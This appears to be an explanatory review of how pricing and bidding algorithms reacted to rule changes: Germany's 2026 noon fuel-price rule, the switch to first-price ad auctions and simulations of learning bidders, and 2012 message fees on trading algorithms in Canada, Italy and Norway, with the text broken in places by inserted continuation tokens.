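Germany introduced the rule during an oil shock. Between the start of the war on Iran on 28 February and 25 March, prices rose by almost 28 cents a litre for E10 petrol and 51 cents for diesel, according to Cartel Office figures that tuenews (2026) reported. A committee paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites the Cartel Office's concern about how often stations changed their prices. The law was meant to make prices more transparent and reduce short-term spikes. The government's bill left price cuts unlimited to preserve competition.

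The argument for the rule is that it helps drivers compare prices. If prices can only fall between one noon and the next, a driver who sees a cheap station in an app at 9 a.m. can be sure that it will be at least as cheap when they arrive an hour later. Easier comparison should then make expensive stations lose more customers.

But a predictable price is also easier for rivals to follow. Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026), in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, make this point about price transparency in general. Information that helps drivers compare prices also lets each station see what the others charge, which can help stations coordinate, particularly now that automated pricing is common. Jung and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Denter (2026) in which a rule of this type may raise the expected average price or leave it unchanged.

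A station that can raise its price only once a day has a reason to set it high. Suppose the best price for the afternoon will be either €1.80 or €1.90, depending on rivals and the wholesale market. If the station charges €1.80 when €1.90 would have been best, it earns 10 cents a litre too little until noon the next day. If it charges €1.90 when €1.80 would have been best, it can lower the price within minutes. Before April, it could correct both mistakes equally fast.

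The other stations' behaviour adds to this. Before the rule, one station had to end each round of undercutting by raising its price first, and it risked losing customers until the others followed. Under the rule, they can all raise prices together at noon. Later in the day, a station considering a cut knows that if its rivals match it, they will all be stuck at the lower price until the next noon. *'Pumpers' profit margin increased'* (2026) reports that the motoring club ADAC warned before the rule took effect that stations would cut prices less often for this reason.

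### Fewer price changes, larger jumps

Prices immediately began changing much less often. Germany's federal government, in *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), puts the average number of changes at 20 to 22 a day before the rule and 6 or 7 after it. Prices now peak once a day instead of seven or eight times. They are lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon and highest between noon and 4 p.m.

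The heise article *ADAC: Austria model makes refueling more expensive* reports that the average noon increase in the first two and a half weeks was about 9 cents for E10 and 10.5 cents for diesel. Prices then fell slowly until early evening and stayed near the daily average until the next morning. ADAC attributes this to oil companies adding a risk surcharge at noon and removing it only gradually, as one would expect under a rule that limits rises but not cuts.

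According to Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules*, ADAC also reported record differences under the new rule between the highest and lowest prices of an average day, of 14.6 cents for E10 and 18.4 cents for diesel. In July, the Cartel Office said in *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) that the rule had led to far fewer price fluctuations. Both can be true because prices change less often but move further over the day. A driver who has to stop just after noon on a long journey is worse off, while one who can always fill up at 10 a.m. may be better off.

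Before the change, Richter (2026) worked through five scenarios for the consumer website benzinpreis.de in *Prognose der Auswirkungen der geplanten 12h-Spritpreis-Regel*, dated 12 March. He predicted cheaper mornings and more expensive afternoons and evenings, with a noon jump of about 31.5 cents and a daily swing growing from about 9 cents to more than 28. He was right about the cheaper mornings and the noon peak, but the actual jump was about a third of what he predicted, and the swing was roughly half to two-thirds.

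The rule did not address stations' opening hours. The economist Justus Haucap said in September that some stations had changed these too, because they could no longer earn such large margins at night (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Kritik an Spritpreisregel*, 2026). Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, mention that commentators had already asked whether the rule would affect opening hours.

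### The effect on margins

It is harder to tell whether the limit raised the average price drivers paid, because the war was moving prices at the same time. Jung and colleagues therefore studied margins. They subtracted taxes and fees from each station's price and compared the rest with the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading region. Their data run from 18 March to 15 April, about two weeks on each side of the change, and cover 14,681 stations for E5 petrol and 15,034 for diesel.

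They used an *interrupted time series*, a method that extends the earlier trend past the date of a change and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. In simplified form, their equation is

margin = station's usual level + β₁ × after + β₂ × day + β₃ × (after × day) + weekday and holiday adjustments

Here "after" is 0 before 1 April and 1 from that date, and "day" counts the days. β₁, the coefficient of interest, measures the sudden shift in margins when the rule began, and β₃ measures any change in the trend afterwards.

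The estimated increase for petrol, β₁, was between 5.7 and 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the adjustments included. With all of them, it was 5.7 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8. The same estimate for diesel was 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −3 to 7. The diesel estimate is not statistically significant because its interval includes zero, but the data are also consistent with an increase as large as the one for petrol.

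Day-by-day estimates of the petrol effect peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Easter fell in that first week, so the peak may partly reflect holiday traffic. The trend after the change was not clearly different from the one before it, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the remaining effect would last.

The table below uses the fully adjusted estimates and adds the differences between groups to the effect for each reference group. The brand figures come from a separate calculation, so they do not average to the first row.

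| Stations | Petrol margin, cents per litre | Diesel margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|---|
| All | +5.7 | +2.3 |
| Small brands and independents (under 50 stations) | +6.7 | +3.5 |
| Medium brands (50 to 399) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Large brands (400 or more) | +5.9 | +2.5 |
| West | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| North | +5.7 | +2.3 |
| East | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| South | +6.4 | +3.9 |

Jung and colleagues emphasise that small brands reacted more strongly. The difference is statistically clear but small, as large brands' petrol margins rose by almost nine-tenths as much. In *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, a press release from ZEW, one of the two institutes behind the study, Haucap suggests that large companies hold back because they are more likely to attract competition authorities' attention. The study's introduction describes the effect as weaker or absent in eastern Germany, but the study's estimates show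 a larger rise in petrol margins there than in the west.

*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, a working paper listed by the research institute RWI, gives a second estimate: an increase of nearly 5 cents for petrol and no discernible effect on diesel. It uses a Bayesian structural time series model, which predicts the path that prices would have taken without the change and compares it with the actual path. The two estimates may not measure the same thing. Jung and colleagues' margins exclude value-added tax of 19%, so their rise of 5.7 cents would add about 6.8 cents at the pump. If the working paper's 5 cents refer to the price that drivers pay, its estimate is about a quarter lower.

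Jung and colleagues had data on prices but not on how much fuel stations sold at each hour, so neither figure is necessarily what the average driver lost. If many drivers switched to filling up in the morning, the average price they paid rose by less than the average displayed price.

### Was the rule the cause?

The rule took effect at every station in Germany on the same day, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this and present their result as evidence of a break at the time of the reform. Their 423,823 petrol observations all come from the same 29 days, so if something else pushed up petrol margins across the country at the start of April, adding more stations would not help to detect it. The agreement between the two studies does not rule this out either, since both look at the same country and the same date.

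The war is the most obvious alternative explanation for the wider margins. Subtracting wholesale prices removes much of the shock, but pump prices usually follow rising costs quickly and falling costs slowly, a pattern known as "rockets and feathers", so a sudden drop in wholesale prices widens margins for a while even without a new rule. The diesel estimates already swung between about −15 and +5 cents before the reform, so Jung and colleagues place little weight on the later ones. Petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their starting point, which makes their jump in April much more convincing as an effect of the rule.

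The German government told parliament that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped sharply to about its level in late March. Jung and colleagues, however, found that petrol margins were still nearly 6 cents higher in those later days. The results may differ because each used a different wholesale price. The government also reported that the gap between crude oil and wholesale petrol prices widened in early April and stayed wide. If German wholesalers were charging more relative to prices in the Rotterdam region, some of what the study counted as retail margin went to refineries and wholesalers.

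That might help to explain why about two-thirds of the independent stations in a trade association survey wanted the rule abolished, even though independents had the largest measured gains (dpa-AFX, *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel*, 2026). They may have kept less of the money than the study's margins suggest, or they may dislike the rule for other reasons, such as its effect on their opening hours.

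The timing of the law creates two further problems. Richter's forecast shows that the plan was public by 12 March, six days before the study's data begin. Stations could have adjusted their prices in anticipation, so the "before" period may not show normal behaviour. The noon rule also took effect alongside two other measures that strengthened the Cartel Office, one of which targeted abusively high prices. If these measures affected margins, they should have lowered them, which would mean the noon rule's own effect was larger than the estimate. They could also explain the large brands' restraint.

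Jung and colleagues borrowed Assad's brand categories but did not identify which stations used algorithms, so the role of pricing software remains unclear. A direct test would apply Assad's method to stations before April and check whether margins rose more where all local rivals had software. The immediate jump is consistent with companies planning for the rule and changing their programs' instructions, or typing in a higher price at noon. Algorithms that learn from experience would have needed longer. If they took about a year to learn higher margins after 2017, two weeks of data from 2026 could not show what they will learn under the new rule.

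The rule seems likely to have raised petrol margins in the first two weeks, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain. There is no good evidence that it lowered them. The most useful next step would be to compare German petrol prices with those in a country that had the same oil shock but no new rule or other government intervention.

### Earlier rules in Austria and Western Australia

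Germany copied the rule from Austria, which introduced a limit of one increase a day in 2009. Increases took place at midnight until a 2011 reform moved them to noon. Researchers agree that the Austrian rule made prices more stable, but they disagree about its effect on price levels. Breiderhoff and Dewenter describe one study in which the 2009 rule lowered prices, mainly for petrol, though the effect shrank over time. In another, the 2009 rule had no significant effect but the 2011 version lowered prices. Rengier and Preetz cite research that found higher profit margins for oil companies. They also report that the Cartel Office's president, Andreas Mundt, had publicly expressed reservations about bringing the model to Germany.

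A second Austrian measure causes part of the confusion. At about the same time as the 2011 reform, Austria launched an official website that lists the ten nearest stations but gives prices only for the five cheapest. Stations therefore have to compete to be seen, much like the sellers in Johnson and colleagues' simulated marketplace, and those outside the cheapest five reveal less to their rivals. Germany publishes every price. So even if the two Austrian measures together lowered prices, Germany adopted only the limit on price rises, and the lower prices may have come from the website.

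Western Australia tried a stricter rule in 2001. Stations had to set a price once a day and keep it for 24 hours, without any cuts. Prices fell at first because the rule disrupted the sellers' coordination. According to Wang (2009), as summarised by Breiderhoff and Dewenter, the sellers then adapted their strategies and coordinated again, and the rule had little lasting effect apart from smaller fluctuations. The early German result points in the opposite direction, but the Australian case shows that the first weeks after a rule change may not reflect its final effect.

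### The price register as a monitoring tool

Few rule-setters can observe their market as closely as the Cartel Office. Stations must report a price increase within five minutes, so a computer can find every rise outside the permitted time. In the first month, less than 3% of price changes deviated from the rule, and well over 90% of those fell between 11:30 and 12:30. The German government attributes these deviations at least partly to technical difficulties with the new system.

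Even a small percentage of deviations from the rule can amount to many cases. Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt massenhaft verletzt* (2026) reported that the economics ministry of Saxony-Anhalt, one of Germany's 16 states, had counted around 10,000 deviations by mid-July, and that 151 of the state's 450 stations were involved in April alone. Fines can reach €100,000, but the Cartel Office only collects the cases and passes them on to the states, which have to investigate and punish violations. SWP's *Wer sanktioniert Spritpreis-Sünder?* described a backlog of data between the Cartel Office and the local authorities.

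The register is also meant to help detect illegal price agreements, according to the Bundestag's *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*. This is much harder than checking when a price rose. If every station raises its price by 9 cents at noon, they may have an agreement, they may be colluding tacitly, or each may be protecting itself against setting its only increase too low. The prices look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the stations' costs, their sales and the instructions in their pricing software. The Cartel Office can demand detailed cost information only in a formal investigation.

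The operators of benzinpreis.de argued in *Kaum Kontrollen der Spritpreis-Meldungen durch das Bundeskartellamt* (2025) that the office did not make full use even of the data it had. They said it did little analysis of its own and relied almost entirely on tips from consumers, citing the office's answer to a freedom of information request and their own research. The criticism predates the noon rule, and the office has since reorganised the division responsible for fuel. In May 2026 the division had 15 staff, nine of whom worked on the register.

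Publishing the prices also changes the market the office monitors, because a station's software can read the same data as a driver's app. Breiderhoff and Dewenter report that prices rose slightly after the register started in 2013, while more recent research finds small reductions. A regulator could keep the full data private and show the public only the cheapest stations, as Austria's website does. It could then still monitor every station, and rivals would have less information to coordinate on.

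### Tax cuts, a price cap and the future of the rule

The noon rule was still in force in late September, but opposition was growing. Schleswig-Holstein put a proposal to abolish it on the 25 September agenda of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and ADAC also wanted it abolished. According to ADAC's figures for that month, diesel prices varied by 17 cents over the day, still more than before the rule. Haucap put the number of price changes at eight a day, so the new pattern had lasted almost six months. No comparable estimate of margins covers the summer or autumn.

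The law requires the economics ministry to evaluate the rule and report to parliament one year after its introduction. By then the rule's effect will be difficult to separate from those of other measures. The government cut fuel tax by about 17 cents a litre for two months from 1 May and made a second cut, for three months, in the autumn (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Weg für neuen Tankrabatt frei*). On 2 December the cabinet approved a cap on fuel prices that is due to start in January, although economists doubt that it will work (Koch 2026, *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet*).

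A cap would change the stations' incentives again. Breiderhoff and Dewenter cite evidence that even regularly adjusted caps can become a reference point for sellers. Stations move their prices towards the cap, which brings prices closer together and makes tacit collusion easier. If the noon rule is still in place when the cap starts, stations will be able to raise prices only once a day, at noon, and could use the public cap as a target.

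## The switch from second-price to first-price advertising auctions

In the late 2010s, most of the large exchanges that auction online advertising space switched from charging the winner the second-highest bid to charging the winner's own bid. The bidders are software, since nobody could bid by hand in the few milliseconds available. Outsiders rarely know which algorithms the bidders use, but the field data in this section come from 2017 to 2019, before LLM agents.

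### How the software bids

When someone opens a web page, its publisher offers the advertising slot for sale through an exchange. Advertisers usually give a budget and a goal to a *demand-side platform*, a firm whose software decides which slots to bid on, which ad to show and how much to offer. The highest bid wins if it reaches the reserve price, or minimum price, and the ad appears as the page loads. Each showing of an ad is an *impression*, and bidders usually state prices per thousand impressions.

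Suppose a thousand impressions are worth $5 to one bidder and $3 to the next. In a *second-price auction*, the first bidder can safely bid $5, because it pays only $3. A lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the auction, while a higher one could only win it extra auctions at a loss. The bidder doesn't need to know anything about its rivals.

In a *first-price auction*, a bidder that values an ad slot at $5 and wins with a bid of $5 pays $5 and makes no profit. To profit, it has to bid below its value, which the industry calls *bid shading*. How far below depends on how many rivals there are and what they are likely to bid. The switch therefore made each bidder's best bid depend on how the others bid, which it had not before.

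Bichler, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, trace the switch partly to a practice called header bidding. Publishers had begun to collect bids from several exchanges and sell to the highest bidder. The competition between exchanges worked like a first-price auction, but each exchange still ran its own second-price auction, which made it hard to work out a good bid. Advertisers also distrusted the minimum prices that sellers set in second-price auctions. Google's exchange, which handles about half the market, switched in 2019.

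### A worked example with two bidders

If two bidders' values for an impression are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. In a second-price auction, both bid their full value, so the seller earns 1/3 on average.

If a bidder's rival in a first-price auction always bids half its value, the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. A bid of b then wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value v earns 2b(v − b) on average, which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half its value is therefore each bidder's best response to the other doing the same. The seller receives half the higher value, which averages 1/3, the same as in the second-price auction.

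This is an instance of the *revenue equivalence theorem*, which goes back to work by William Vickrey in 1961. If bidders draw independent values from the same distribution, maximise profit and have fully adapted, the two formats bring the seller the same average revenue. The theorem does not cover the period when bidders are still adapting.

| Format and bids | Seller's revenue | Bidders' average profit |
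|---|---|---|
| Second price, both bid full value | 1/3 | 1/6 each |
| First price, both still bid full value | 2/3 | 0 each |
| First price, one halves its bids | 13/24 (about 0.54) | 1/12 for that bidder, 0 for the other |
| First price, both halve their bids | 1/3 | 1/6 each |

If neither bidder changes its software, the seller's revenue doubles immediately. The first bidder to adapt increases its profit, but its share of wins falls from a half to a quarter. Its profit returns to its level before the switch only when its rival adapts too. A platform that judges its software by the number of auctions it wins may mistake this drop in wins for a fault and undo the change.

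If bidders still bid their full value after the switch, revenue in this example rises by 50% with three bidders and by 25% with five. The gain shrinks as bidders are added because the highest and second-highest values get closer together.

### Prices after publishers switched

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) uses an unusually good natural experiment. Publishers on one exchange switched to first-price auctions at four different times, so those that had not yet switched served as the control group.

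Prices per impression rose immediately, by between 35% and 75% according to Goke and colleagues. The textbook example predicts roughly this increase for auctions with a handful of bidders that have not adapted at all, although real values are not spread so evenly.

After some of the later switches, the rise in price faded. Goke and colleagues attribute this to bidders learning to shade their bids. Prices returned to roughly their old level, as revenue equivalence would predict. The fading is less certain than the jump because it depends on how they specify the statistical model. The last of the four switches produced no significant jump. By then many demand-side platforms had already encountered first-price auctions elsewhere and may have had suitable software ready.

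The price increase also varied with the bidders' software. In 2017, prices rose by 39% for bidders that used the exchange's own bidding algorithm and by 84% for the others. The exchange had an advantage because it was changing the rule and could change its algorithm to match. Similarly, in Johnson and colleagues' simulated marketplace, a new display rule worked better once the sellers' software could see who held the slot.

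The control group is imperfect because the same platforms bid for both groups of publishers. If the platforms moved money away from the newly expensive publishers, they would have raised prices in the control group, and the true jump would be larger than the estimate. If overbidding used up their budgets and left less to spend on the control group, prices there would have fallen, and the true jump would be smaller.

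### Ads that stayed too expensive

Average prices cannot show whether individual bidders learned, so *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) looks at individual bids around another switch, in early 2019, on an anonymous platform. The platform had announced the date widely and changed the rule for all auctions in the market at once.

On one large American website, revenue and the average price rose at first, then returned about five weeks after the switch to the levels estimated for the site without it. The estimate was based on sites in foreign markets where the platform changed the rule later. This looks like the pattern that Goke and colleagues attribute to learning.

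The individual bids do not fit that explanation. Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied 19 million bids that four major bidders placed for 11 long-running ads, from one month before the switch to three months after it. They compared bids from the same bidder for the same ad and place on the page. Bids fell by only about 5% on average, while the cost per impression rose by about 35% and stayed there.

A higher cost does not prove that a bidder is making a mistake, since its rivals may have become more aggressive. The test therefore asks what an impression would have to be worth for the observed bid to make sense. Let x be that value, b the bid and G(b) the chance of winning with it. If the bidder does better with b than with a bid that is lower by s, then

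G(b) × (x − b) > G(b − s) × (x − b + s)

which rearranges to

x > b + s × G(b − s) / [G(b) − G(b − s)]

Suppose a bid of $1.00 wins 20% of auctions and a bid of $0.80 would win 15%. The higher bid earns more only if an impression is worth more than 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.15/0.05 = $1.60 to the bidder. If the bidder offered $1.10 for the same ad before the switch, when its best bid was its full value, then a bid of $1.00 now earns an average of 2 cents per auction, while $0.80 would earn 4.5 cents.

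Alcobendas and Zeithammer estimated each bid's chance of winning from rival bids in similar auctions held within a few hours of it. On average, the bids made sense only if impressions had suddenly become at least 30% more valuable. Bids for eight of the 11 ads were not shaded enough, and the average gap did not narrow over three months. Seasonal demand is a poor explanation for the gap because it would have built up gradually, and the gap appeared at once.

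The same bidder could adjust well on one ad and badly on another. In the first month, one bidder cut its bids by about 30% on one ad and raised them by 24% on another. All three bidders with several ads in the sample overbid throughout on at least one of them. This makes it hard to divide the bidders simply into sophisticated and unsophisticated ones, and Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that they may not have paid enough attention to old campaigns. Anecdotal evidence from the time suggests that most of these bidders did not account for the reserve price, which they could ignore under second-price rules but not under first-price ones.

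If these bidders kept overbidding, something else must have brought the average price down. Other bidders may have shaded more, or moved their money to other websites, and the platforms may have bid more carefully on new ads. The increase in wins suggests that competition weakened. For two months, the median ad in the sample won more than twice as many auctions as before the switch. In the third month, the ads entered about as many auctions as before on average, but still won about 50% more.

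Average prices on the website could therefore return to normal while some advertisers kept overpaying. Eleven long-running ads are not a representative sample, and newer campaigns may have adapted much faster. Still, a rule-setter watching only the average price would have concluded after five weeks that the bidders had adjusted.

Learning to shade is also difficult. A bidder tends to bid low on impressions that its rivals also value less, so its record of how often low bids have won makes them look safer than they are. To find out what a lower bid would achieve on a given kind of impression, the bidder has to keep trying different bids on that kind, and it loses some auctions as a result.

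### Q-learning bidders that settle on low bids

Bidders overbid when they fail to adapt, but bidders that learn can also bid less than the seller would like. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) gave an early demonstration by simulating two Q-learning bidders, which learn the value of each bid by trial and error. Both valued every impression at 1 and could choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The competitive outcome in either auction format is for both to bid 0.95.

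After a million auctions, the second-price bidders were bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, they settled on much lower bids, and the seller's average revenue was 0.24. The bidders kept no record of past auctions beyond their estimates of each bid's payoff, so they could not deliberately punish a rival for bidding more. The threat of a price war, which is the usual explanation of tacit collusion among sellers, is therefore hard to apply here.

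The cause lies in what a bidder gains by bidding slightly more than its rival. Suppose both bid 0.20 and split the wins evenly, so that each earns 0.40 per auction on average. One of them then experiments with a higher bid:

| Bid against a rival at 0.20 | Profit under first price | Profit under second price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (wins half the time) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
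| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so all bids above the rival's earn the same. A bidder that happens to try 0.80 has no reason to lower its bid, and its rival must then bid at least 0.80 to win anything. Bids therefore rise to the maximum.

Under first price, the best response to a rival's bid of 0.20 is 0.25, one step higher. The rival starts losing and tries other bids, and both may end up bidding 0.25. Each then earns 0.375 per auction, down from 0.40 when both bid 0.20. Their stored estimates still reflect the higher payoff at 0.20, so both eventually return to it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the bidders keep experimenting for 100 million auctions, the bidders kept moving among several pairs of low bids. Revenue did not fall to 0.05, because bidders at the lowest bid can only experiment upwards.

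Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations:

- *Second-price auctions are simpler, because one bid is best whatever the rival does.* They tried auctions in which the winner paid a mixture of the two bids. Even a small weight on the winner's own bid removes this simplicity, but the bidders still became competitive when the weight was small.
- *First-price bidders have fewer profitable bids to discover.* They restricted experiments to one step up or down, which gave both formats one profitable direction. The results hardly changed.
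- *Second-price bidders never happen upon low bids.* They started both bidders at 0.40. With enough experimentation, the second-price bidders left for competitive bids and the first-price bidders stayed low.

When they added an artificial pull towards lower bids, second-price bidders also tended to settle below the competitive level. This supports the idea that first-price bids stay low because the winner has an incentive to lower its bid to just above its rival's.

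Banchio and Skrzypacz removed the problem by giving each bidder the lowest bid that would have won after each auction. In the original simulation, a bidder could update its estimate only for the bid it had just made. With the added information, it could calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all its estimates. Once both bidders had moved from 0.20 to 0.25, this information showed that 0.20 would now lose. Their estimates for 0.20 fell, so they stopped returning to it, and bids rose close to the competitive level.

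Google introduced this kind of feedback when it switched to first-price auctions in 2019, by telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won. The simulation suggests that the feedback could matter as much as the auction format, provided the bidders' software uses it. In petrol and online retail, by contrast, information about rivals may help sellers coordinate. Memory may explain the difference. A seller that remembers its rivals' prices can punish an undercutter, whereas the simulated bidders could use the information only to judge their own bids. Bidders with longer memories might use Google's feedback to punish rivals as well as to judge their own bids.

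### Lower revenue without collusion

Some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching to first price. The Q-learning result offers one explanation, but Bichler, Gupta and colleagues found another that involves no collusion. Demand-side platforms often spend a fixed budget for an advertiser and compete on *return on investment*, the profit per dollar spent. A bidder that maximises return on investment shades its bids more than one that maximises profit.

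Suppose an impression is worth 1, and a bid of 0.50 wins half the time while a bid of 0.60 wins 70% of the time. The higher bid earns more profit on average (0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, against 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25). But the profit on a win is only 67% of the price paid at the higher bid (0.40/0.60), compared with 100% at the lower. Multiplying these returns by the chance of winning gives an expected return of about 47% for the higher bid and 50% for the lower, so a bidder that maximises its expected return chooses the lower bid.

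In a second-price auction the bidder's own bid does not set the price, so bidding full value remains best for either goal. Bichler, Gupta and colleagues proved that in their model, bidders with this goal always bring the seller less under first price than profit-maximising bidders would. When values are evenly spread, there are at least three bidders and the reserve price is close to zero, each bids the fraction (N − 2)/(N − 1) of its value, where N is the number of bidders. A profit-maximiser would bid (N − 1)/N, and would bid the lower fraction only if it faced one rival fewer.

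With three bidders, that means bidding half the value instead of two-thirds, and the seller earns 25% less than in a second-price auction. The loss is about 6% with five bidders and 1% with ten. It is largest when few advertisers compete, such as for an unusual audience.

Bichler, Gupta and colleagues also tested whether software would learn to bid this way. Three bidders competed in 10 million auctions using *bandit algorithms*, which learn how much each bid earns by trying new bids and repeating successful ones. Each bidder was given a new value for the item in every auction and saw only its own results. With each of three common algorithms, and with mixtures of them, bids approached the predicted equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain by changing its strategy alone. None of the algorithms systematically bid below it.

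The later experiment does not refute the Q-learning simulation, because the two differ in more than the algorithm. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two bidders with a fixed value, while the later experiment had three bidders with changing values and a different goal. Bichler, Gupta and colleagues say they have not shown that collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets, where demand, budgets and competitors keep changing. Their result still means that a fall in revenue after a switch is weak evidence of collusion. An investigator would also need to know what the bidders were trying to maximise, which exchanges and regulators cannot observe directly.

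### When to measure the effect

An exchange that judged first-price auctions by the first few weeks would have seen a large revenue gain. On the website that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied, revenue was still significantly above its predicted level in the third week but no longer different from it after the fifth. Based on the models, revenue could later settle at the old level, or below it if bidders pursue return on investment or learn to keep bids low. The early gain can therefore overstate the lasting effect or even have the opposite sign. The first study of Germany's noon rule measured margins at a similarly early stage.

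Ordinary platform experiments have the same problem. Before its own switch, Google spent several months testing first-price auctions on 10% of the inventory in its ad-management system, the trade publication Digiday reported in 2019. Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that such short tests are likely to greatly overestimate the long-run profit from first-price auctions. Bidders may also decide that a tenth of the auctions is too few to justify rewriting their software.

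Waiting longer makes it harder to attribute a change in revenue to the auction format, because over several months advertising budgets change with the seasons, other exchanges alter their rules, and bidders enter and leave. Staggering the switch across publishers helps, as long as some keep the old rule until bidders have had time to adjust to the new one.

An exchange can also check directly whether bidders have adjusted, because it sees bids as well as prices. Bids from the last weeks of second-price auctions show roughly what impressions were worth to each bidder, and the exchange can compare them with later bids for the same ads. If many bidders still bid close to their old amounts, part of the extra revenue will probably disappear once they adapt.

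## Fees on messages from trading algorithms in Toronto, Milan and Oslo, 2012

In 2012, Canada's market regulator and the stock exchanges in Milan and Oslo began charging trading firms for the messages their software sends, such as new orders, changes and cancellations. The three charges had similar aims but different results. The agents in this section are trading algorithms that predate LLM agents. Researchers saw the messages, mostly under masked identities, but not the programs that sent them, so they identified the algorithms by how many messages they sent or how quickly they cancelled orders.

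### Why market makers send so many messages

A trader on a stock exchange can post a *limit order*, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, or send a *market order*, which accepts the best offer available. A market maker posts limit orders both to buy and to sell. If it offers to buy a share at $9.99 and sell one at $10.01, it earns 2 cents when one investor sells to it and another buys from it. In return, the two investors can trade at once without finding each other.

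The market maker can lose money when its offers become out of date. If news makes the share worth $10.05 and the market maker has not yet withdrawn its offer to sell at $10.01, a fast trader will buy at that price and the market maker will lose 4 cents. Its program therefore cancels and replaces its offers whenever there is news or a related price moves, and most of the offers never lead to a trade. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) found that high-frequency market makers in Canada posted about 33 orders for every trade they made, a figure called the *order-to-trade ratio*.

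At a fee of 0.01 cents a message, a market maker that sends 500 messages per trade pays 5 cents on each trade, while an investor who sends five pays a hundredth of that. The market maker can pass the fee on by widening its spread slightly. It can also update its offers less often, but then fast traders will trade against its outdated prices more often, and it will need a wider spread to cover those losses too.

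The three rule-setters had different reasons for wanting fewer messages. Canada's regulator has to process every message in its surveillance system and wanted the heaviest users to pay for this. The Oslo exchange argued that excessive messages force all its members to spend more on computers and bandwidth. In Italy, the head of the securities regulator CONSOB told a Senate committee that sudden cancellations can mislead investors about how many shares are really on offer, which makes manipulation easier. One form of manipulation is *spoofing*, in which a trader tries to move the price by posting large orders that it intends to cancel.

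### Canada's charge for a share of all messages

Until April 2012, Canada's regulator, then called IIROC, recovered its costs from firms according to trading volume. From then on, it divided its technology costs among firms by their share of all messages and its other costs by their share of all trades. It expected about 85% of firms to pay less and 15% to pay more.

The new charges were small. Malinova and colleagues cite a bank's estimate of 0.022 cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade for the first month. The average heavy user in their data sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day, so its messages would have cost about $55 a day, or 1.1 cents per trade. The flat charge per trade was a bigger change for such a firm, since Malinova and colleagues estimate that a typical trade of 200 shares had previously cost 2.2 cents in regulatory fees. Because the reform introduced a message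 fee and changed the charge per trade at the same time, comparing March with April cannot separate their effects.

Even so, the heavy users cut their messages by about 31%. Malinova and colleagues think that uncertainty explains much of this reaction. To estimate its bill, a firm had to predict both its own messages and everyone else's, and the regulator did not publish the market-wide total. The invoices that firms received in advance were also misleading. Their message rate included the cost of a second surveillance system, which the regulator was about to stop charging for, as TMX Group, the owner of the Toronto exchange, explained two days before the change in *IIROC Market Regulation Fee Clarification* (2012). Six weeks later, opinions on the size of the fees still differed. At a conference covered in Flanagan's *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (2012), one speaker said high-frequency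 traders were paying less than some people had expected, and another said the size of the message fees had surprised some firms.

Charging by share also made each firm's fee depend on how many messages the others sent. If the regulator had to recover $850,000 a month from 3.3 billion messages, which is close to the estimates by Malinova and colleagues, each message would cost about 0.026 cents. If the other firms cut their messages by 30%, the price would rise to about 0.037 cents, and a firm that changed nothing would pay roughly 43% more. Each firm would therefore have more reason to cut back when it expected the others to do so. But if all firms cut back by 30%, their shares and fees would stay the same.

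Malinova and colleagues measured the effect on 248 companies in March and April 2012. The average gap between the best price and the midpoint of the spread grew from 6.4 to 7.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent). After adjusting for market volatility, the increase was about 0.5 basis points, or 24 cents on a 200-share trade at the average share price. The average heavy user paid only 4 to 5 cents in extra charges on such a trade, so market makers were not simply passing on the fee. Most of the widening probably reflects the cost of outdated offers. In the five minutes after a trade, prices moved further against the trader whose offer had been accepted than they had before the fee.

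The study has no comparison group, because the fee applied to every Canadian exchange at once. Malinova and colleagues adjusted for volatility in the United States and saw no similar drop in American messages, but another event in Canada that April could have affected the result. Some firms began to cut back on messages in the last days of March, which would make the estimates too small.

### Who paid in Canada

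The 2012 version of the study found that small investors paid wider spreads. The 2013 version found this only for institutions, but it also found that small investors lost more on their limit orders, which make up almost half their trades, because the price moved further against them afterwards. Korajczyk and Murphy describe a 2018 version in which small investors' spreads rose by 0.9 basis points.

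Korajczyk and Murphy examined institutions more closely. Their data cover some 60 billion messages from January 2012 to June 2013, in which they identified about 1.2 million institutional orders of at least $100,000. They classified a trader as high-frequency mainly if it typically cancelled an order within 250 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to react. In the six months around the change, the cost of an institutional order changed by approximately

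3.0 − 0.98 × ln(order size / $100,000) basis points

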